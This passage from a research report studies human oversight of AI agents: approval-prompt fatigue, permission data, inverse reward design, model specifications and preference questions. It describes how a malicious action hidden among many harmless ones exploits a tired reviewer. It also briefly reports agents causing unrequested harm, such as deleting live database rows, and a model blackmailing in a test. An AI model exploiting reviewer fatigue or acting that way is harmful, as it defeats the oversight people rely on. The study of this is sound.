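| Perfect | 5 | 100% | 1.4 hours |
| Testers early in a session | 5 | 17% | 8.2 hours |
| All testers | 5 | 13.6% | 10.2 hours |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 5% | 27.8 hours |
| Perfect but slower | 30 | 100% | 8.3 hours |

The five seconds and the one in 1,000 are assumptions, so the comparison between the rows matters more than the hours. A reviewer who caught everything could spend up to about 37 seconds on each prompt and still use no more time per catch than one who spent five seconds and caught 13.6%. But at 37 seconds per prompt, the review would take more than seven times as long in total.

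Inattention also makes the overseer less useful in the previous section's off-switch example. With a 10% chance of harm, the gain from waiting was 4q, so it falls from 4 with a perfect overseer to about 0.54 when q is 13.6%. If each minute of her attention subtracts one unit from this gain, waiting is worthwhile only if she spends less than about 33 seconds on each decision, compared with four minutes for a perfect overseer. If the chance of harm is only 1%, her limit falls to about three seconds, barely enough to read a prompt.

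These limits assume that she never stops a good action. If the chance of harm is 10%, blocking more than about 6% of good actions would cancel the whole gain from catching 13.6% of harmful ones. If the chance is 1%, blocking only about 0.5% of good actions would cancel it.

### Approval prompts in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post. That rate alone doesn't prove that they have stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. But users push back much more often when the agent shows them a plan.

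Users' settings are clearer evidence that many people don't want to answer the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

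Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A language model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

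The users in this comparison were not randomly assigned to a mode. Those who approve commands manually may do so because they work on more sensitive systems, where the same mistake causes more harm.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, reversing the ranking found among flagged sessions. The field data are consistent with the tester experiment but support its result only weakly.

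### Where developers put their attention

Experienced developers seem to know that watching an agent work is a poor use of their time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most used software agents every day. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and when they did, they mostly skimmed the record of the agents' actions. Some looked into a problem only when a run took unusually long.

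The developers put more effort into setting limits, planning the work with the agent and reviewing the result. Many split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately, so there was less to watch. They also checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

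Developers reviewing the finished code found it harder to understand because they hadn't written it. Each time they asked for a fix, they had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Some saved time by assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts can fail when the agent departs from the plan or the tests don't cover the mistake.

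Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews are useful for finding out how people oversee agents, but not for estimating how common each habit is or how many errors get past it.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of its users is much larger and suggests a similar move away from approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News puts the figure at more than 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

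Experienced users may stop approving routine steps and save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. But someone who no longer gets prompts has to interrupt the agent to change its course, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. An interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reproduced in The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product.

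### A simulation of a tired reviewer

If each prompt leaves a reviewer less attentive to the next, then asking for more approvals could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen because they are hard to judge. A program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

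$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to that point, 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews, and 20% from 65 reviews onwards.

With this reviewer, sending every action for approval let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%. As the program sent more actions for review, safety first rose because the program approved fewer dangerous actions itself, then fell because the tired reviewer approved more of them.

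An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to miss anything.

Turan acknowledges that the curve follows from an assumption about fatigue, which no data from real reviewers support in this exact form. People in the tester experiment also got worse after many prompts, but they caught only 17% of dangerous commands even when fresh, while the simulated reviewer starts out perfect. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so breaks make no difference. The simulation shows how extra oversight could backfire, but a company can't use it to decide how many prompts to allow.

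### Fewer prompts and better displays

Some evidence suggests that people miss so much because companies give them a badly designed job, and that they would do better with fewer prompts and more useful information. In the card-game study described earlier, people who supervised three robots got more done when the robots interrupted them less often and at better moments. The 1,053 testers also did better before they had seen many prompts, but even then they caught only 17%. Cutting the number of prompts therefore isn't enough if each remaining one is as hard to judge as before.

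A filter that removes most of the harmless prompts could help more, because dangerous actions would make up a larger share of what the reviewer sees. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 89% of dangerous actions while flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. (These rates come from two separate tests, so combining them is only illustrative.) The classifier would flag about five of every 1,000 actions, and nearly one in five of those flagged would be dangerous. A person who spent a full minute on each flagged action and judged them all correctly would need about five and a half minutes per catch, compared with 10.2 hours for the inattentive reviewer.

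The person would still never see the 11% of dangerous actions that the classifier missed. The calculation also assumes that the person's judgement is perfect, and the tester experiment didn't measure how well people judge actions that a filter has picked out. The NTSB notes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so making dangerous actions a larger share of what they see should help, though it's unknown by how much.

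Better displays have had less success so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several on an agent that looks things up on the web, starting with its existing display, a long list of steps and screenshots. In one task, 12 people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of them got a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those users noticed.

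The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed. Another 12 people judged finished answers with both the old and new displays, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds on average compared with 271. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size.

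The reported averages imply that participants spotted 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A row of green ticks may have reassured them, even though some ticks were wrong because they relied on the agent's own account of its work.

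Thirteen out of 24 (54%) is far better than 13.6%, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. These participants also had nothing else to do and took about four minutes per answer. An overseer could reasonably spend that long reviewing a finished piece of work, but not on each of dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with long use, because people who hand work over to agents gradually lose the skills they need to check it. They want developers to add pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying work. This is a position paper that draws on research into other kinds of automation, and it doesn't test the proposals on people overseeing agents. Most of these measures would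 also increase the human time that oversight takes.

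## Estimating preferences from a specification

An agent that could work out its limits from what people have already written would need nobody to watch it or answer its prompts. People would only spend time writing the specification. But people leave things out of specifications. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes reward design as a repeated cycle of testing and adjusting, in which the designer of a complex application has to foresee every obstacle the agent might meet.

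In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a method that requires less foresight. The agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete definition of it. They compare this to how people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that the others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, the agent considers which goals would have led the designer to write this reward function for the environment she had in mind.

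### From one reward to a range of rewards

The method applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells a robot crosses. The designer writes a proxy with weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. The agent wants to know the true weights, w. It proceeds as follows:

1. It works out how it would behave in M̃ if it followed the proxy, and records the average feature counts of that behaviour, φ̃.
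2. For each candidate w, it calculates how probable it is that a designer with those wishes would have written this proxy.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how likely each candidate is.
4. It draws a sample of candidates from the updated estimate and chooses the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest.

The probability in the second step is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

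The designer is therefore more likely to write a proxy when the behaviour it produces in M̃ scores higher on the true reward. As in the choice rule from the first section, β measures how reliably she picks a good option. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she might have written. Without it, a candidate for the true reward that gave every behaviour a high score would look likely whichever proxy she wrote.

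### The lava example

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might encounter lava.

Some invented numbers show what the robot can learn from her proxy. In the training area, it can reach the target over six cells of dirt or four cells of grass. Each dirt cell costs 1 point. Alice either dislikes grass, at 3 points per cell, or doesn't mind it, at 1 point, and the robot starts out thinking these equally likely. She could write a proxy that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the first. With β at 1, the probability that she would do this if she disliked grass is

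$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6} + e^{-12}} \approx 0.998$$

If she didn't mind grass, the probability would be e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.12. The chance that she dislikes grass therefore rises from 50% to about 89%.

Her proxy provides no evidence about the value of lava. Neither route in the training area contains lava, so she would be equally likely to choose this proxy whatever that value was. The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even though the proxy contains no penalty for it.

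After deployment, the robot can reach a target by crossing four cells of dirt and two of lava, or by taking a detour over ten cells of dirt. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

| Value of a lava cell | Crossing the lava | Going round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +10 | +16 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −24 | −10 |

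A robot that takes the proxy literally gives lava a value of 0 and drives across it. A robot that is uncertain about lava also drives across it if it plans for the average result, and goes round only if it compares the worst cases.

A test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had the same outcome, with an agent that infers rewards from demonstrations. When the agent planned for the average reward, cutting across a tile of unknown value scored 8.0 and the detour 5.2. When it subtracted two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, cutting across scored 2.7 and the agent took the detour.

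Worst-case planning needs a reference point for its scores, and the choice of reference point can change what the agent does. Suppose action A is worth 5 points under one candidate reward and 1 under another, while action B is worth 3 and 2. If scores are measured relative to B, A's worst result is −1, so the agent chooses B. If they are measured relative to A, B's worst result is −2, so the agent chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring scores relative to the robot's behaviour in the training environment, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Someone therefore has to choose the reference point separately from the reward that Alice wrote.

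### Results in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, and the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava. Another version gave the robot two sensors that agreed throughout training. In the test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Since Alice's proxy could have relied on either sensor, the cautious robot preferred the target that both recognised. It was fooled by the lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally.

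The harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. When the researchers fitted the proxy directly to those numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as before. When they instead ran the numbers through a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, both robots did much worse, because the classifier labelled some lava cells as the target before the robot could be cautious about them.

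No human designer took part. In the simpler tests, a program picked the proxy at random, and in the harder ones the researchers chose it. The model also assumes that designers make random mistakes, but real designers probably make systematic ones, such as forgetting the same kinds of hazard every time. Lavaland is therefore evidence that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether they hold for people.

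### Less human time, more computation and caution

Inverse reward design adds very little to the designer's work. Besides the reward, the agent needs only a description of the environment the designer had in mind, which she will usually already have if she tested the reward in simulation.

The computer does much more work, because calculating Z̃(w) exactly requires finding the best behaviour for every proxy that Alice could have written. With five features and ten possible weights for each, that is 10⁵ = 100,000 planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this by using a sample of proxies. Alternatively, the agent can treat the training behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times and apply inverse reinforcement learning. Even so, they describe planning as a bottleneck, and they tested the method on small grids. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with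 Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies similar caution during training by optimizing the policy against a whole set of plausible proxies.

Caution can also lose reward. If the lava cells in the table above turn out to be worth +10 each, the robot gives up 26 points by going round them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect the solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions, an approach called active inverse reward design, which again takes some human time.

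### How long a reward takes to write

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) measured the time people spend writing a reward. Designers usually look for one reward that works in every training environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues instead let people write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each one as evidence about the same true reward and combines them by multiplying the probabilities from the formula above.

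Thirty people recruited online designed rewards for a navigation task on a grid, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a table and a vase. They used sliders to set weights, such as how much the arm should avoid the person's head. Designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average, and in new environments the robot's shortfall from the best possible score was 69.8% smaller.

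The experiment also provides some evidence that inverse reward design works with real designers. In the grid task, the robot did better in new environments when it treated a single reward written for all the rooms as evidence instead of following it literally, but it still did worse than with separate rewards.

The time saved depends heavily on how the problem is divided among the rooms. In follow-up tests on the grid, separate design was clearly faster with five rooms, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with three, seven or nine. Separate design helped most when each room contained three or four of the five relevant types of terrain. If every room contains all five, the designer has to balance all five each time, so splitting up the work helps little.

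People also finished faster in rooms where many different rewards produced the right behaviour. But those rooms told the robot less about the true reward, and it did worse in new environments afterwards. Choosing easy test rooms can therefore save a designer time at first but lead to more mistakes later.

These figures leave out the work of deciding what the robot should do. The researchers showed participants the path that the robot should take, so that everyone had the same goal, and asked them to find weights that produced it. A real designer has to work out the right behaviour herself, and she may overlook hazards that the robot should avoid.

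### Wishes that a room already reflects

The way people have arranged a place can show some of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a room with a breakable vase in the middle. Alice tells a robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

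The robot considers the histories that could have led to the room as it finds it, s₀, and how probable each would be if Alice's reward had weights θ:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It looks for the θ that makes the present state most probable, then adds this inferred reward to the one Alice specified. For example, suppose that if Alice didn't care about the vase, she would have a 50% chance of breaking it each time she crossed the room. After ten crossings, the vase would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being intact if she didn't care, and would certainly be intact if she took care. A robot that started with even odds and found the vase intact would put the probability that she cared at 99.9%.

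In the vase test, the robot inferred a penalty for breaking the vase and went around it. The robot can also infer which changes people want. In another test, it saw that one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running, and inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It put in the second battery when the train needed it. A robot that simply avoided changing anything would have let the train stop.

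The inference goes wrong when Alice had no opportunity to cause the damage. Shah and colleagues moved the vase off Alice's route and onto the robot's. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing and broke it. When the robot wasn't told where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of her possible histories took her past it.

The robot can also draw the wrong conclusion from real evidence. In the battery test, it inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because the room would look almost the same whether she wanted to get rid of them or to run the train. The robot also has to assume how long she has been there. If it finds two apples in a basket and thinks she has had 100 steps to pick them, it concludes that she doesn't much want apples.

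This method takes none of Alice's time, since she arranged the room for her own purposes, but it still requires work from the designer. Shah and colleagues told the robot exactly how every action changes the room, hand-picked the features it should consider, such as the number of broken vases, and tuned the balance between the inferred and specified rewards. They describe these assumptions as unrealistic and present the results as a proof of concept.

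### Written principles for language models

The specification for a language model is usually a document in ordinary prose. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of written principles to compare answers, and its judgements replace people's ratings of which answer is less harmful. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of a safety specification and trains it to reason about that text before it answers.

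One document can replace labels for many situations only if the model applies it beyond the cases it was trained on. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives some evidence that models can do this. Training a model on prompts very similar to a test for blackmail made blackmail much rarer in that test but didn't improve the model's results on a separate assessment of its behaviour. Training it on documents about the company's written principles and stories about AI systems that behave well had a broader effect.

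Writing a specification takes a lot of work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, the company's published principles for its models, and that many more have reviewed it. OpenAI has revised it substantially since 2024 in response to feedback and new products. This set-up work recurs, but it is spread over every conversation the models have.

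People also have to check whether models follow a specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test with 596 prompts, in which a language model grades the answers against the Model Spec. The grader was more accurate when it also had a short note on what counts as compliance for each prompt, although Guo and Wolfe point out that the document should in theory be enough. Researchers reviewed every prompt and note by hand, and people labelled sample answers to check the grading. The document therefore saves people from labelling each new model's answers, but they still have to label some to check that the grader is reliable.

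OpenAI's GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. *SpecEval* (2025), an earlier audit of several companies' models against the companies' own published principles, found a best average score of 84%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. The prompts are also everyday requests, so compliance could be worse when users try to trick the model.

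Models follow a specification less well when its principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. All five OpenAI models they tested failed to comply clearly with the Model Spec on 1.1% of a random sample of these requests, and on 5.1% of a sample where the five models disagreed strongly.

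Zhang and colleagues also found disagreement among the three language models that judged whether each answer complied. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. If capable models interpret a principle differently, more automated grading won't settle what its author meant.

Software can help people find some of these problems. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model look for pairs that no answer could satisfy together. It reported 13 possible contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five by hand, at a cost of $11.12 each. One arises when a user wants explanatory comments added to code that contains a syntax error, with only code in reply. One rule forbids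 changes the user didn't ask for, while another requires code that runs. Checking 13 candidates takes far less human time than comparing more than 80,000 pairs of rules.

### What the author never considered

The main objection to relying on a specification is that it contains no guidance on things its author never thought about. Checking the text more carefully won't reveal these gaps, because a search for contradictions can only compare written rules. OpenAI makes a similar point when it compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which "cannot anticipate all possible cases". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating its judgement. Judgement can extend to cases that no rule covers, but people then have to find out whether the model's judgement is good, which they can't do by reading the document.

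Caution only partly solves the problem. A robot that uses inverse reward design can avoid lava even though Alice never thought of it, which is an improvement on taking her reward literally. But the robot has to recognise that the lava is unfamiliar, and the classifier in Lavaland shows how easily this can fail. It also has to consider at least one possible reward that penalises lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, a weighted sum of those values probably couldn't represent what Alice wants, so they wouldn't expect the method to work well.

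The agent also needs an acceptable alternative. The robot in the example could take a detour over familiar dirt, but in a newly furnished house every route might pass something it hasn't seen before. If it stops each time, someone has to come and help. Each stop counts towards r in the formula for human time, so a method that was supposed to need people mostly at the start ends up needing continuing oversight.

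Worst-case planning also ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose each lava cell either subtracts 10 points or has no effect. On average, the detour is better only if the chance of harm is above 30%. If each cell could subtract 1,000 points, the detour is better whenever the chance is above 0.3%. A worst-case planner takes the detour in both situations, however small the chance, as long as the harmful possibility is in its sample. This rule is sensible for lava, but it would also make a robot avoid harmless things that are new to it, such as a rug.

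For software agents, the Model Spec's guidance on side effects leaves more room for such trade-offs. According to OpenAI, an agent should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, and balance this against finishing the task quickly and well. The guidance can cover actions that nobody listed, provided the agent recognises which ones are hard to undo. Guo and Wolfe's published prompts don't yet cover agents, so their compliance rates don't measure how often agents follow that guidance.

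## Asking questions before the agent starts

A robot that doesn't know whether it may cross a rug can ask its owner before it sets off, instead of taking a long detour or stopping halfway. The owner spends a few seconds answering, and if the answer settles the matter, nobody has to watch the robot cross. But a robot that asks about everything would soon take more of her time than it saves. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that one comparison between two behaviours carries little information, whereas a demonstration records what the person did at every step, so the robot has to choose its questions well.

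### Informative questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate. At first it considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be right. To rule out as many speeds as possible, it could split the range in half and ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. But she can't tell the two apart, so her answer would be nearly random.

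Their own rule picks the question Q with the highest expected information:

$$I(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - E_w\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big]$$

Here q is her answer, w is the set of weights that describes what she wants, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about her answer. The second is how unsure she would be herself, averaged over the preferences she might have. The best questions are therefore ones whose answers the robot can't predict but she would find obvious.

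Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to prefer slow or fast movement, and shows her one example of each. The information it can expect depends on how reliably she picks the one she prefers:

| Chance that she picks what she prefers | Expected information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

The robot would need to ask more than 70 questions that a person answers with 55% reliability to learn as much as it learns from one she answers with 90% reliability. A hard question therefore wastes her time even if she answers it as quickly as an easy one.

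An older rule, called volume removal, picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate preferences. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule gives its highest score to a question that asks someone to compare a behaviour with itself. The rule works in practice only because the search for a question usually finds a more useful one with a lower score.

The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer has to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth. The robot should then stop once no question is expected to add more information than the time spent answering it is worth. Looking further ahead wouldn't change this, because earlier answers can only reduce the information that a later question is expected to add.

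Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a physical robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen each one. Participants found the questions chosen for information easier to answer in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those answers, so the same number of questions produced a better result. The groups were small, and the information rule depends on a model of what people find easy, which may not fit every user.

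### Choosing among candidate rewards

Inverse reward design, described in the previous section, learns only from the designer's final reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) splits the design work into a series of questions. In each one, the designer picks from a few candidate rewards the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent then updates its estimate of the true reward with the same inference rule as inverse reward design.

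In their example, Alice is designing an agent that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, which is a flight with an overnight leg. Suppose the training environment contains the three flights below. (The prices come from the example, and the other details are one way to complete it.)

| Price | Layovers | Red-eye | Cost under the reward Alice writes | True cost to Alice |
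|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | 11 | 14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | 7 | 10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | 13 | 13 |

Alice starts with a reward that counts only the price, and the agent picks the $6 flight. She sees that the layover is the problem and adds a penalty of 5 per layover. The agent now picks the $7 flight. This is the right choice, so she stops there without thinking of red-eyes. The $7 flight would have been the best choice for any red-eye penalty below $6, so the agent can learn almost nothing from her reward about how much she minds them. If it later has to choose between a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, it will buy the red-eye. This is a mistake, because the red-eye comes to 9 and the daytime flight to 8 once her dislike of red-eyes is counted.

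To find out how much Alice minds red-eyes, the agent can ask her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. The first counts only the price, so the $6 flight scores highest. The second adds a penalty of 3 for a red-eye, so the $8 flight scores highest. Alice has to compare two inferior flights, and she chooses the second reward because the $8 flight has a total penalty of 13 for her and the $6 flight has 14. Since both flights have one layover, the agent can infer that avoiding a red-eye is probably worth more than $2 to her.

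If the agent assumes that people sometimes choose by mistake (with β at 1), it expects someone who minds red-eyes by $3 to make this choice 73% of the time, and someone who doesn't mind them to make it 12% of the time. If the agent started out thinking both equally likely, it now puts the chance that she minds at 86%. The average penalty is then about $2.58, which is enough for the agent to buy the $8 daytime flight.

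Small sets of candidates can reveal more than large ones. If Alice picks the best of five rewards once, there are only five possible results, but comparing them two at a time can eventually put all five in one of 120 possible orders. Small sets also take less computing, because the agent works out the behaviour only for the few rewards in the question, not for every reward Alice could have written.

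Mindermann and colleagues also tried a second type of question, in which Alice sets the weights of one or a few features while the agent fixes the rest, so she doesn't have to compare rewards that differ in many ways at once. These questions worked even when she could adjust only one feature, and her answers could reveal preferences about combinations of features, such as minding a layover only on an overnight trip.

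### What twenty questions achieved

The tests covered two simulated tasks, with 20 questions in each experiment. In one task, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a small grid with 20 objects, some of which it should approach and others avoid. In most of the tests, the agent started with a million candidates for the true reward. With five options per question, it would take at least nine questions to single out one candidate, even if the questions were perfectly chosen and the answers were perfect.

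Agents that chose informative questions did much better in new environments than agents that asked random questions or used ordinary inverse reward design, and they often recovered the true reward exactly. In a separate comparison with 10,000 candidates, even small, randomly picked sets of candidates overtook the one-shot method after as few as five questions. Larger sets did better on the first question because they quickly show what is best in the training environment.

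No person answered the twenty questions. A program produced the answers with the same formula, including the same error rate, that the agent used to interpret them. Real designers may make other kinds of mistakes. At a minute each, twenty questions would take 20 minutes, but designers may need much longer than a minute to judge which of five reward functions leads to the best behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues also assume that people answer large questions as accurately as small ones, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

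The method also can't learn about anything missing from the training environment. Alice's training flights included red-eyes, so the agent could ask about them even though she had forgotten to mention them. It couldn't have asked about the lava in the previous section, because the training area had none.

### Asking again when something new appears

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the agent continues to ask questions after deployment. It stores the environments it meets until it has a batch of, for example, five. It then chooses a question that should be informative across the whole batch, and the person answers it separately for each environment. The updated reward estimate carries over to the next batch. While the agent is unsure, it prefers actions whose reward it can predict with confidence.

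In one simulated test where each new batch contained features the agent had never seen, the agent reached the best possible performance after about 40 answers. When all the features were present from the start, it needed 10 to 30, depending on the size and number of batches. Spreading the questions over many environments worked better than asking several about the same one. By comparison, active inverse reward design with a single training environment came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward.

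Liampas counts a question about a whole batch as one query, even though the person may have to give ten answers. He also tried asking for a single answer for the whole batch, but the agent's estimate then failed to settle on one reward. A reward that works best in one room may work badly in another, and a single answer can't show that difference.

These answers also came from a program. If real people answered, not all of their work would come before the agent starts. Each batch would add to r in the formula for human time, although r should fall as the agent meets fewer new things. The agent also has to finish collecting a batch before it asks about it, so the questions come too late for its first encounter with an unfamiliar hazard. Until then, only its caution protects it, and in some tests that caution kept the robot near its starting point.

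### Questions that could change the decision

A robot can be very uncertain about something that makes no difference to what it should do. Minimax regret provides a way to leave such things out. The regret of a policy π, under a given reward r, is how much worse it does than the best policy for that reward. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss over all the rewards R that are still possible:

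$$MR(\pi) = \max_{r \in R}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi)\Big]$$

where V is the total reward that a policy can expect. The robot adopts the policy with the lowest maximum regret and asks questions that could reduce it further.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between three routes. It knows how long each one takes but not how much the owner would mind tracks on her carpet or lawn.

| Route | Time cost | Possible cost of tracks | Maximum regret |
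|---|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 5 | 0 to 10 | 7 |
| Along the corridor | 8 | none | 3 |
| Across the lawn | 30 | 0 to 100 | 125 |

The robot is most uncertain about the lawn, but asking about it would waste the owner's time, because she would prefer the corridor even if she didn't care about the lawn. It is more useful to ask about the carpet, since her answer could change the route. Suppose the robot asks whether she would mind tracks there by more than 5 points. If she says yes, the corridor is certainly best. If she says no, the robot should cross the carpet, with a maximum regret of 2. Asking whether she would mind by more than 3 points would show which route is best, whatever her answer.

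Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, tested questions that ask whether the reward for one action in one situation is above a certain value. Their program looks for a reward that has a wide range of possible values and that would be collected often, either by the current policy or by the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. It then asks whether that reward is above the midpoint of its range.

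In 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the program found near-optimal policies after fewer than 50 questions. It needed more to prove that it had found the best policy, but still fewer than 100 on average. It asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. By the end, about 68% of the original uncertainty remained, because resolving it wouldn't have improved the policy. A simpler program that always halved the widest range left only about 16% of the uncertainty, but its policies improved more slowly.

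The saving was larger in a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers. The problem had 900 combinations of situation and action, and 200 questions covering 12% of them reduced the regret almost to zero. When the program planned for the worst case instead of the lowest regret, its questions covered 68%.

These figures come from a simulated user who knew the true reward and never made a mistake. Real people find it very hard to put numbers on how much they like something. Regan and Boutilier suggest replacing each number with a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, which is easier but still takes some thought. Their method also treats every answer as final, so one careless reply could permanently exclude the true reward.

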